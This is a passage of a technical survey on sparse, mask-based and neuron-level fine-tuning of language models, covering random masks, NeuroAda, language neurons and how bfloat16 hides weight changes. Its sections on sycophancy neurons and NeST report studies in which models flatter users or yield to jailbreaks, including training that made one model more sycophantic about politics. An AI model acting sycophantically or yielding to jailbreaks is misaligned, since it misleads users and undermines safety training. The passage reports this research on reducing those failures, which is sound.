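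Song and colleagues reduce the memory needed for gradients with a hook, a function that runs as soon as one matrix's gradient is ready. The hook copies the selected entries and discards the rest, so the full gradients of all the matrices are never in memory at the same time. For Llama 7B with 5% of the weights trained, they list 51 GiB of total memory, compared with 111 GiB for full fine-tuning. Recomputing activations instead of storing them lowers these totals to 16.5 and 76 GiB.

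These savings depend on the implementation. When Ilin and colleagues profiled their own SIFT runs on Llama 3 8B, peak memory was 78.5 GiB, slightly more than the 77.9 GiB of full fine-tuning, even though SIFT's optimizer averages took up only 160 MiB instead of 30 GiB. Another of their sparse methods needed 46.2 GiB, less than LoRA's 54.9 GiB, and processed 10% more tokens per second than LoRA. Like SIFT, it computed a full gradient for each matrix, but its mask did not depend on gradients.

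### NeuroAda's bypasses

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroAda*, avoid both the mask and the full gradient. For each row of a weight matrix, NeuroAda selects the $k$ weights with the largest absolute values before training starts. It leaves these weights alone and adds a trainable number, initially zero, beside each of them:

$$h_{\text{out}}=Wh_{\text{in}}+\Delta h_{\text{in}},\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\theta_{ij}&\text{if } j \text{ is selected in row } i,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

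The program stores $\Delta$ as a list of values and column indices. With $k=1$ and 4,096 rows, the list takes 16 KB, whereas a mask with one bit per weight would take 2 MB. The optimizer's averages shrink from 134 MB to 33 KB because it keeps them for only 4,096 numbers. After training, the operator adds $\Delta$ to $W$.

On LLaMA 7B, with between 0.02% and 10% of the parameters trained, NeuroAda's bypasses mostly performed about as well as training the selected weights in place on commonsense questions and school mathematics. But NeuroAda led on the commonsense questions by about 9 points when 6% of the parameters were trained, and by about 14 points at 10%. Both methods can produce exactly the same functions, so the difference must come from optimization. Rounding is one possible cause. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, adding a small step to a large weight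 may leave it unchanged, while a separate number that starts at zero can accumulate many small steps.

On Llama 3 8B, NeuroAda used up to 60% less memory than the masked version and processed 16.6 examples per second, compared with 1.1. The large speed difference is probably due to an inefficient masked implementation, since Ilin and colleagues found that sparse training was faster than LoRA.

The comparison with LoRA covers eight commonsense and six arithmetic datasets. In it, NeuroAda trained 20 weights per row, for a total of about half as many parameters as LoRA.

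| Model | Parameters trained, LoRA / NeuroAda | Commonsense, LoRA | Commonsense, NeuroAda | Arithmetic, LoRA | Arithmetic, NeuroAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.83% / 0.40% | 74.7 | 82.7 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.67% / 0.33% | 80.5 | 85.3 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83% / 0.40% | 77.6 | 84.3 | – | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70% / 0.34% | 80.8 | 87.3 | – | 70.7 |

The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, while Zhang, Cao and colleagues tuned NeuroAda's settings on LLaMA 7B. The lead is much smaller against stronger methods. On Llama 3 8B, DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, scored 85.2 on the commonsense datasets, and SMT, which trains selected blocks of weights, scored 86.8. NeuroAda with one trained weight per row (0.017%) scored only 83.4 on the same datasets, about two points below two methods that edit activations and train slightly more parameters.

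One result suggests that NeuroAda's settings did not transfer well between models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3 8B scored 63.7 with one trained weight per row but 47.8 with twenty. The twenty weights include the one, so training them could have produced the same higher-scoring solution.

### Sparse and low-rank updates at equal budgets

Ilin and colleagues compared sparse and low-rank updates more evenly. They gave each method as many trained parameters as LoRA has at rank 8, which is 5.6 million for Llama 3.2 1B and 21 million for Llama 3 8B. They tried eight learning rates per method and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out training problems. The table gives average accuracy on six arithmetic benchmarks, using the better of a one-epoch and a three-epoch run.

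| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.6 | 23.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| LoRA | 61.1 | 73.2 |
| Mask: largest gradients (SIFT) | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| Mask: random | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| Mask: smallest weights | 59.3 | 79.0 |
| Mask: smallest weight × input | 55.5 | 72.7 |
| Best mix of a mask and LoRA | 62.2 | 79.1 |

The fourth mask rule scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input. The score measures how much the layer's output would change if that weight were zero. Researchers who prune models delete the weights with the lowest scores. Ilin and colleagues train them instead, and suggest that these weights can change more freely because the model depends on them less. Their results support training small weights but not including the input norm, since masks based on size alone worked better on both models.

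LoRA beat every pure mask on the smaller model and lost to all but one on the larger, 8B model. Each entry is a single run. On AQuA, a five-option multiple-choice test, LoRA scored 24.4% and the random mask scored 45.3%, a difference that accounts for three quarters of the random mask's 4.7-point overall lead on the 8B model. The experiment is decent evidence that sparse updates can compete with LoRA at the same budget, but weak evidence that they are better.

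### Random masks as a control

The random row in that table tests an assumption behind most of these rules, that some weights are much better to train than others. Early evidence supported it. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) reports that in the BitFit experiments, training a random subset of weights did not perform as well as training the biases.

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) found that training a randomly chosen subset of weights works well if the learning rate is high enough. They trained random entries of the query and value matrices in Meta's OPT models on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 examples for each. They tuned the learning rate for every method and averaged the scores over the tasks.

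| Method | Share trained | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 0.05–0.24% | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random mask | 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random mask | 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random mask | 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

The number of trained weights mattered more when there was more training data. After training on all 27,300 examples of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, OPT 1.3B scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with a random 0.1% of its weights trained, and 74.5 with a random 0.01%.

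The best learning rate rose as the mask became sparser. For Llama 2 7B on SST-2, it was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 with 1% of the weights, 0.001 with 0.1% and 0.01 with 0.01%. Xu and Zhang explain this with linear regression, where gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate stays below a limit inversely proportional to the largest curvature of the loss. Keeping a random share $p$ of the weights multiplies that curvature by roughly $p$, so the limit rises by a factor of about $1/p$. High rates are also necessary because each weight has to move further when few can be adjusted.

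The same consideration can make a selection rule look better than it is. On its first step, Adam moves each selected weight by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient $g_i$. For a set $S$ of selected weights, the loss therefore falls by about

$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}|g_i|.$$

At a fixed learning rate, training the weights with the largest gradients gives the largest possible first drop in loss. But a random mask whose gradients add up to a tenth as much gives the same drop at ten times the rate. In experiments by Ilin and colleagues, the best rate for both models was 0.001 with random masks and 0.0001 with largest-gradient masks, and at these rates the random masks performed better.

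How much of the gain a random mask keeps varies between experiments:

- On two small language tasks, Song and colleagues' random masks averaged 1.5 to 2.2 points less than SIFT, and the gap widened when they trained fewer weights.
- On five image datasets, GPS averaged 91.4% and one random weight per neuron 90.8%. Training only the classifier gave 79.3%, so random selection kept about 96% of the gain.
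- Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried the largest, smallest, highest-gradient and random weights in each row. Averaged over several budgets, the four rules scored between 77.7% and 79.2% on commonsense questions and between 35.9% and 36.5% on mathematics.
- Compared with the best pure mask in Ilin and colleagues' table, the random one kept 98% of the improvement over the base model at 8B and 89% at 1B.

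Spreading out the trained weights seems to matter more than choosing them by score. Xu and Zhang also tried training whole columns of a matrix, which did worse than training scattered entries, and the gap grew as fewer weights were trained. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.1% of the entries fill about four columns, so the update depends on only about four of the 4,096 input values. If the same number of entries is scattered, each row and column has about four. On the image datasets, training one random weight per neuron also did as well as training the weights with the largest gradients in the whole network.

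Selecting weights by some importance scores can make a model worse. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, studied a handful of very large weights on which a model depends heavily. Setting them to zero in OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. Training only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights lowered accuracy on four-option science questions from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the matrices that hold most of the largest ones raised accuracy to 64.2%, and LoRA on those matrices raised it to 68.7%. All runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, and a lower one might have done less damage to the large weights. NeuroAda trains large weights without such a collapse, but it selects the largest in each row rather than the extreme outliers of the whole model.

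Random masks work in reinforcement learning too. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on tasks where a program checks each answer. They drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights to train, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Any two of these masks share only about 0.5% of their combined weights, so no particular subset was necessary. Masks confined to the first or last layer did worse. Performance fell sharply when only around 0.01% of the weights were trained, and training collapsed more often with masks than without.

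Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions in which a training step can usefully change the model, which they estimate at 44 for one task. A random mask with many more weights than that should approximate a step in any of these directions. This explains why many masks succeed but not where they start to fail, since even 0.01% of the smaller model is 49,000 weights, far more than 44.

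Which weights are trained may matter more when fine-tuning also aims to preserve the base model's behavior, but the evidence conflicts. In *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026), a mask trained to protect an image generator's original outputs beat random masks of the same size on both the new images and the old ones. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) tested masks inside LoRA's matrix $B$ on Qwen2.5-3B and found that random masks led to less forgetting than gradient-based ones at all four densities between 5% and 30%, with one run at each.

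## Adapting individual neurons

A mask can also select whole neurons, meaning whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. Training scattered weights may well work better, but neurons are easier to study. Researchers can record a neuron's activation on any text, so they can look for neurons that respond to Maltese or to dangerous requests and train only those.

### The weights of one neuron

In a gated feed-forward layer, neuron $i$ has one row in the gate matrix, one row in the up matrix and one column in the down matrix:

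$$\theta_i=\{W_{\text{gate}}[i,:],\;W_{\text{up}}[i,:],\;W_{\text{down}}[:,i]\}.$$

These are the vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $d_i$ from the layer's formula. The two rows determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the column is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

How much a neuron can learn depends on how open its gate is. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one position, the gradients for the neuron's three vectors are

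$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_i}=a_i\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial u_i}=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(d_i\cdot\delta)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g_i}=\text{SiLU}'(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,(d_i\cdot\delta)\,x.$$

When $g_i\cdot x$ is strongly negative, SiLU and its slope are both close to zero, and so are all three gradients. Training therefore barely changes a neuron whose gate stays closed on the training text. As a result, choosing active neurons can work better than choosing at random, even if the active ones have no special connection to the task.

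### Scaling activations instead of training weights

IA3, which Liu, Tam and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves a neuron's weights alone and multiplies its activation by a trained factor $s_i$:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i s_i\,a_i\,d_i.$$

A factor of 2 doubles the neuron's contribution, 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses it. No factor can change which inputs activate the neuron or the line along which it moves the residual stream, whereas training the weights can change both. IA3 also rescales keys and values. For Llama 3.1 8B, IA3 trains 458,752 factors for the neurons and 65,536 for the keys and values, about 0.5 million in total.

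After training, an operator can merge the factors into the model by multiplying each column $d_i$ by its factor and doing the same for the key and value matrices. The merged model differs from the base model in up to 2.1 billion weights, or 27% of the total. IA3 is among the methods that train the fewest parameters, but merging it changes relatively many weights.

LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) is a counterpart for attention heads. It selects 3% to 10% of them and adds a trained offset vector to the output of each. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads with outputs of 128 numbers, so LoFiT trains roughly 4,000 to 13,000 offset parameters. Each layer combines its heads' outputs linearly, so its offsets together add one fixed vector to the residual stream at every position. IA3's effect, by contrast, varies with the text because it is proportional to each activation.

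### Choosing the neurons

Many selection rules start from activation statistics. Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. For each language $k$, researchers estimate the probability $p_i^k$ that neuron $i$ is active, divide by the sum over languages to get $\tilde p_i^k$, and compute

$$\text{LAPE}_i=-\sum_k \tilde p_i^k\log\tilde p_i^k.$$

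A low score indicates that a neuron is language-specific. With twelve languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores 2.48, while one active on 90% of Maltese text and 2% of text in each other language scores 0.97.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead select neurons with steady activations. They run the training examples through the model and keep neurons with positive activations whose standard deviation is less than a tenth of their mean. This finds neurons that are reliably active on a task, but it doesn't exclude neurons that are just as active on other inputs.

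Researchers can choose which neurons to adapt by training a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's activations to separate two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests. They select the neurons with large weights in the classifier. They can also train the probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and translate its weights back into weights on the model's neurons.

All these methods examine the base model. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeFT, which uses a trial fine-tune instead, as Ansell and colleagues' method does for single weights. NeFT uses cosine similarity to compare each neuron's weights before and after the trial. It then returns to the base model and trains only the neurons with the lowest similarity, meaning those that changed most.

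In NeFT, a "neuron" is one row of the up or down matrix, so the method treats a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights separately. On English-to-Chinese translation with 20,000 examples, Llama 2 7B reached a BLEU score of 22.2 with full fine-tuning, 27.2 with LoRA and 28.7 with NeFT. NeFT trained 9% of the weights, about as many as LoRA. The trial run can be short, since neurons chosen after 800 steps gave a score of 28.5.

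The choice of neurons does not have to be exact either. When Xu and colleagues selected neurons using two different datasets for the same language pair, the two selections shared 63% of their neurons when each contained 3% of the total, and 76% when each contained 12%. Translation quality was nearly the same. Adding neurons that had barely moved in the trial run lowered the score, which is some evidence that the ranking matters, but none of the baselines trains randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found that many of the neurons whose use changed most between two trained models had not been trained. A neuron's activation can change even when its weights are frozen, because its input comes from layers that may have changed.

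### Language neurons

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* applies LAPE to twelve languages with relatively little training text. For each language, the researchers kept neurons from the lowest 5% of LAPE scores that were also highly active in that language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number kept ranged from 1,150 neurons for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh, or 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's weights. They then trained all three vectors of each selected neuron on up to 100 million tokens of web text in the language.

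The table gives averages over the twelve languages. The first score combines translation, reading comprehension and topic classification in the target language, and the second combines six general tests.

| Method | Weights trained | Target language | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA3 | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
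| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Beating full fine-tuning means little here, because full fine-tuning badly damaged the model. Its score on a set of science questions fell from 71% to 20%, and it even translated into the target language worse than before. The researchers trained on raw web text with a batch size of two, and other settings might have preserved more of the model's abilities.

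The random neurons are a better comparison, since they match the language neurons in number and learning rate. On translation the two were almost equal. When translating into English on one benchmark, for instance, the model scored 31.4 with language neurons tuned and 31.0 with random ones, up from 28.8 for the base model. The advantage of the language neurons came mostly from doing less damage to the model's existing abilities on other tasks. Reading comprehension stayed at 67% with language neurons and fell to 60% with random ones. Topic classification rose from 41% to 45% with language neurons and fell to 34% with random ones.

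That advantage may not depend on the neurons being specific to a language. Most of the language neurons are in the upper layers, while the researchers spread the random ones evenly across all layers. A random selection with the same number of neurons in each layer would show whether the layer or the individual neuron matters.

The results also vary by language and model. Maltese gained over 8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.7 on Mistral Nemo 12B, whereas Georgian lost 1.1 on Llama and Slovenian lost 2.4 on Mistral. Languages with more text available tended to gain less, probably because the models were already better at them.

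*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* also compares the trained weights with the originals. In the later layers, the down-projection weights changed three to five times as much as the gate and up weights. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its existing feature detectors and learns new ways to turn those features into output. This is plausible, since the down column determines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but larger changes are not always more important. Training all three sets of weights worked best on average, although some languages did better with only one or two.

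### Neurons for sycophancy

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement with the user. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in Gemma 2 2B and 9B by training about 3% of what they call the MLP neurons.

They generated 20,000 prompts, many with a false claim by the user. One, for example, says that a panel of experts has identified the painters of Die Brücke as Impressionists and asks which movement they belonged to. The model was to learn the correct answer, Expressionism, despite the pressure to agree. The selection worked as follows:

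1. Run sycophantic and non-sycophantic exchanges through the model, and use existing sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features, in nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger.
2. Train a linear probe on about 1,200 examples to tell the two kinds of exchange apart.
3. Use the autoencoders' decoders to translate the probe's weights into one score per unit.
4. Keep the highest-scoring units across all these layers until they account for 20% of the total absolute score. This took 3.2% of the units in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

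Training then changed only these units' weights. The loss also penalized shifts in the output probabilities away from the original model's.

These units are probably coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden neurons, because the decoded scores form a vector with the shape of the layer's input. The paper trains the matching column of the gate and up matrices and the matching row of the down matrix. In the usual storage format, every hidden neuron reads the coordinate through those columns and writes to it through that row.

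Three sets of opinion questions measure how often the model prefers the sycophantic answer to a neutral one. The table gives the percentages. It includes those for a second selection, for which O'Brien and colleagues trained the probe on raw activations, without an autoencoder.

| Model | Units trained | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
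| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw probe | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Autoencoder probe | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Raw probe | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

The training made both models much more sycophantic about politics, although the paper lists the political questions among its improvements. Sycophancy fell a lot on the other two sets, but the 2B model's scores near 50% are hard to interpret. A model could score about 50% by ignoring the user's opinion and answering sensibly, or by picking answers at random. A test of general ability would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't include one. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training just a few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting.

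Both models shifted their position less to match the user's. The mirroring score fell from 4.39 to 2.68 for the smaller model and from 4.25 to 1.80 for the larger. However, both became somewhat more willing to accept delusional statements.

The experiment has no random control, but comparing the two probes partly makes up for this. Their highest-scoring units differed greatly, yet training either selection moved all six scores in the table in the same direction. This suggests that the training data and the loss affected the outcome more than the choice of units did.

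### Neurons for refusal

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains selected neurons to make a model refuse harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. It trains a probe in each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using each neuron's highest activation in the prompt. It then selects the neurons whose probe weights are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

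It then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one shared update for each group. In the paper's notation, which puts a neuron's incoming weights in a column, a selected neuron $i$ in group $c(i)$ gets

$$W'_{:,i}=W_{:,i}+U_{:,c(i)}.$$

NeST applies this shared update to the gate and up matrices and leaves the down matrix unchanged. Sharing reduces the number of trained parameters to 0.4 million on average, but more weights than that change because every neuron in a group receives the update. Training each selected neuron separately takes 5.3 million parameters on average, so about that many weights change in the shared version too. In Llama 3.2 1B, about 1.4 million weights change. These make up about 700 of the 262,144 columns in the gate and up matrices, with 2,048 weights per column.

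Like LoRA's update, NeST's can be written as a product of two matrices, $\Delta W=UC$, where $C$ is a table of zeros and ones that records which neuron belongs to which group. With $k$ groups, the update has rank at most $k$. LoRA trains both matrices, whereas NeST fixes $C$ in advance through its choice of neurons.

The training set had 20,000 examples, half of them plainly harmful requests with refusals and half harmless questions with helpful answers. The test used 1,000 jailbreaks, although the training set contained none. A separate model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives averages over ten text models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, under two judges.

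| Method | Parameters trained | Successful attacks, Qwen3Guard | Successful attacks, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

The reduction is large under both judges, which is good evidence that a small update can change refusal broadly. The evidence that NeST outperforms LoRA is weaker, because its lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.5 when the judge changes, and a higher rank might have helped LoRA.

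The groups of neurons selected in the base models were also useful in later versions of those models. In ten versions that other developers had fine-tuned for subjects such as medicine and mathematics, 53.8% of attacks succeeded. Behrouzi and colleagues trained new updates for the same neurons, which reduced the success rate to 0.8%.

NeST somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on the ARC science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but this was an easy test because the prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

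The probe picks similar neurons each time. Two runs with different random seeds shared 77% of their combined selection, and two sets of harmful prompts gave selections that overlapped by 90%. This consistency does not show that these neurons are the right ones to train. Selecting more neurons worked better. Lowering the threshold from three standard deviations to two cut successful attacks to 0.5%, while raising it to four increased them to 3.7%. None of the baselines trains random neurons. Given the similarity to LoRA, the most useful control would be a table $C$ with the same number of neurons and groups, filled in at random.

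### Selected and random neurons compared

Three other studies include such a control, and two of them report large differences. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report one of these in *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, where they trained 1% of the neurons to translate legal, medical and other specialized texts. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which approximates how much the loss would change without the neuron. They then kept neurons whose scores were informative about every subject rather than only one. Wu and colleagues report the other large difference, for their steady neurons. The table compares these results.

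| Selection rule | Model and test | No fine-tuning | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative across subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, German to English (BLEU) | 39.3 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Informative across subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese to English (BLEU) | 23.1 | 22.7 | 27.1 |
| Steady activation | Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics (%) | 42.9 | 62.2 | 87.6 |
| Steady activation | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (%) | 36.2 | 64.4 | 79.9 |
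| Steady activation | Mistral 7B, school mathematics (%) | 25.2 | 42.3 | 58.0 |

On mathematics, adapting randomly chosen neurons gave 43% to 64% of the gain from adapting selected ones. In the mask experiments, randomly chosen single weights usually kept around 90% or more of the gain. Selection therefore seems to matter more for whole neurons than for single weights, perhaps because scattered weights reach every neuron, including all the active ones.

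Most selection rules that Wu and colleagues tried did well. On Qwen2.5 7B, NeFT reached 83.6% and two other published rules reached 82.9% and 85.8%, all far above random selection. In the translation experiments, only the full method improved on the base model. Averaged over four subjects in German, Llama 3.1 scored 44.3 without fine-tuning, 43.2 with random neurons, 43.4 with the neurons that had the highest importance scores, and 51.1 with the full method. LAPE, which Jiang and colleagues used to look for subject-specific neurons, did no better than random selection on this model. The other three selections' failure is odd, because LoRA and full fine-tuning can usually learn such tasks easily. The settings may have suited one selection and not the others, since the best learning rate can differ between masks.

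The third study found no benefit from selection. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of a task and tested them in other languages. They masked LoRA's update so that it reached only the neurons specific to English, only those specific to the test language, or both. In one task, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's XNLI accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.2% with the English neurons, 80.1% with the Vietnamese neurons and 80.1% with both, compared with 80.5% without the neuron-level training. Accuracy in Hindi and Urdu changed just as little, and random neurons gave similar scores.

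This is compatible with the gains in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement*. In that study, the models were trained on millions of words in the target language, so the language neurons had something new to learn. Mondal and colleagues used only English task data. They also trained the attention layers in every run, which was apparently enough to learn the task and left little for the neurons to add.

They also changed the activations of language neurons directly, for example by fixing them at their average on Wikipedia text in the test language. With Llama on XNLI, this improved accuracy by less than a point at best and often lowered it. Setting the neurons to zero made the model much worse at predicting text in the language but had less effect on its answers. The two selection methods they compared, LAPE and one based on high activation, picked largely different neurons, so a neuron that counts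 as language-specific by one measure may not by another.

The bypasses that Zhang and colleagues train in NeuroAda avoid the problem of choosing neurons altogether, because they reach every neuron.

### Neurons that matter only after training

Choosing neurons by what they do in the base model can miss the ones a new task needs, because if the model cannot yet do the task, those neurons may not be doing anything related to it. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that the neurons that look important before training can differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. They propose predicting which neurons will matter after training. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, and they train the top 20% of these weights.

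They first give each weight a score $E$, an estimate of how much the model's output on the task depends on it. Next they fine-tune the model very slightly, for one pass over 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This produces a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, which indicates the direction of training. They multiply it by a factor $K$ to imitate a full training run and estimate the later score as

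$$E_{\text{after}}\approx E(\theta)+\tfrac12\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's weights. Because nobody knows in advance how far training will go, they average over ten values of $K$. The table gives accuracy for Mistral 7B.

| Weights trained | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
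| All | 69.3% | 94.0% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 43.8% |
| 20% chosen on the base model | 87.5% | 95.5% | 55.8% |
| 20% chosen after the slight fine-tune | 92.8% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| 20% chosen by extrapolation | 98.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

Selection on the base model clearly beat random selection only in arithmetic. It was half a point ahead on language understanding and slightly behind on logic. Most of the improvement in arithmetic came from examining the model after the slight fine-tune, which takes much less compute than a full training run. That agrees with NeFT, where a trial of 800 steps was enough. Chen and colleagues report that the extrapolation helps more as the arithmetic gets harder, because the model then has to change more.

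The size of these gains is less certain than the ranking. Full fine-tuning should be able to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to add and subtract, so its score of 15.7% suggests that the settings were unsuitable, perhaps including the learning rate of 0.00001 that all the methods shared. When Chen and colleagues instead used the scores to set the LoRA rank of each matrix, the differences on logic and language understanding almost disappeared. Arithmetic still improved, from 76.4% with random allocation to 83.5% with scores from the base model and 99.6% with scores from the slightly fine-tuned model.

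With the right measure, the base model may be a better guide to which neurons fine-tuning will change than these results suggest. According to *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry*, a short fine-tune that installs a new behavior concentrates its weight changes on a small pool of neurons. Some were already active and take on a new use, while others were dormant and switch on. Activation statistics miss the dormant ones. A neuron with $g_i\cdot x=0$ has zero activation, but the slope of SiLU there is one half, so training can still open its gate. A score that combines the gate's output with its slope can identify both kinds before training.

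## Which weights change when a model is fine-tuned

Anyone with the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version can subtract one set from the other to see which weights changed. Researchers have done this for dozens of public models. The main dispute is about reinforcement learning, which appears to leave most weights unchanged even when all of them are trainable.

### Three ways to measure a weight difference

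Update sparsity is the share of weights that count as unchanged after fine-tuning. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the $n$ weights before and after, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, it is

$$S_\tau=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{i:\ |\theta^1_i-\theta^0_i|\le\tau\}\Big|.$$

With a tolerance of zero, a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical in the original and fine-tuned model files. High update sparsity doesn't make the model itself sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values.

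The rank of the weight difference describes each matrix separately. Any difference $\Delta W$ is a sum of columns multiplied by rows,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the size of each term. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. A tiny one counts as much as a large one, so researchers also use an effective rank, such as the number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum of their squares.

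Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of weights that two runs from the same base model changed. One-sided overlap, $|A\cap B|/|A|$, is the share of weights changed in the first run that also changed in the second. Jaccard overlap is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. Both depend on how many weights each run changed. Two runs that each change a random 20% of the weights have a one-sided overlap of 20% and a Jaccard overlap of 11%. If each changes a random 60%, the figures are 60% and 43%.

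### Expected footprints

The way each method works determines most of what these measures should show.

| Method | Weights unchanged | Rank of the difference in one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt or prefix | All | 0 |
| Mask over scattered weights | All outside the mask | Can be full |
| Neuron-level adapter | All outside the selected neurons | At most the number of selected neurons |
| LoRA, merged | Almost none in the adapted matrices | At most the LoRA rank |
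| Full fine-tuning | Depends on the run | Can be full |

Sparsity and low rank are separate properties. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight difference with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column has full rank, even though only 0.024% of the weights changed. A merged LoRA update is dense but low in rank. The rank-16 updates in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, have at most 16 non-zero singular values.

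### How bfloat16 hides small changes

Model files usually store weights in bfloat16, which has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing therefore grows with the size of the weight. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart. If a training step moves the weight by 0.000003 from a stored value, the result rounds back to that value. The stored value changes only when the weight has moved more than half the spacing, which takes about 21 such steps in one direction.

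| Weight near | Distance between stored values | Steps of 0.000003 needed to register |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 82 |

A fixed tolerance works badly with a format like bfloat16. Near 0.001, adjacent stored values are 0.0000076 apart, so a tolerance of 0.00001 counts a weight as unchanged even if it has moved to the next value. This tolerance misses the smallest possible change in every weight below about 0.002. When both files are in bfloat16, any difference between them is real, so the tolerance never counts an unchanged weight as changed and can only overstate the sparsity.

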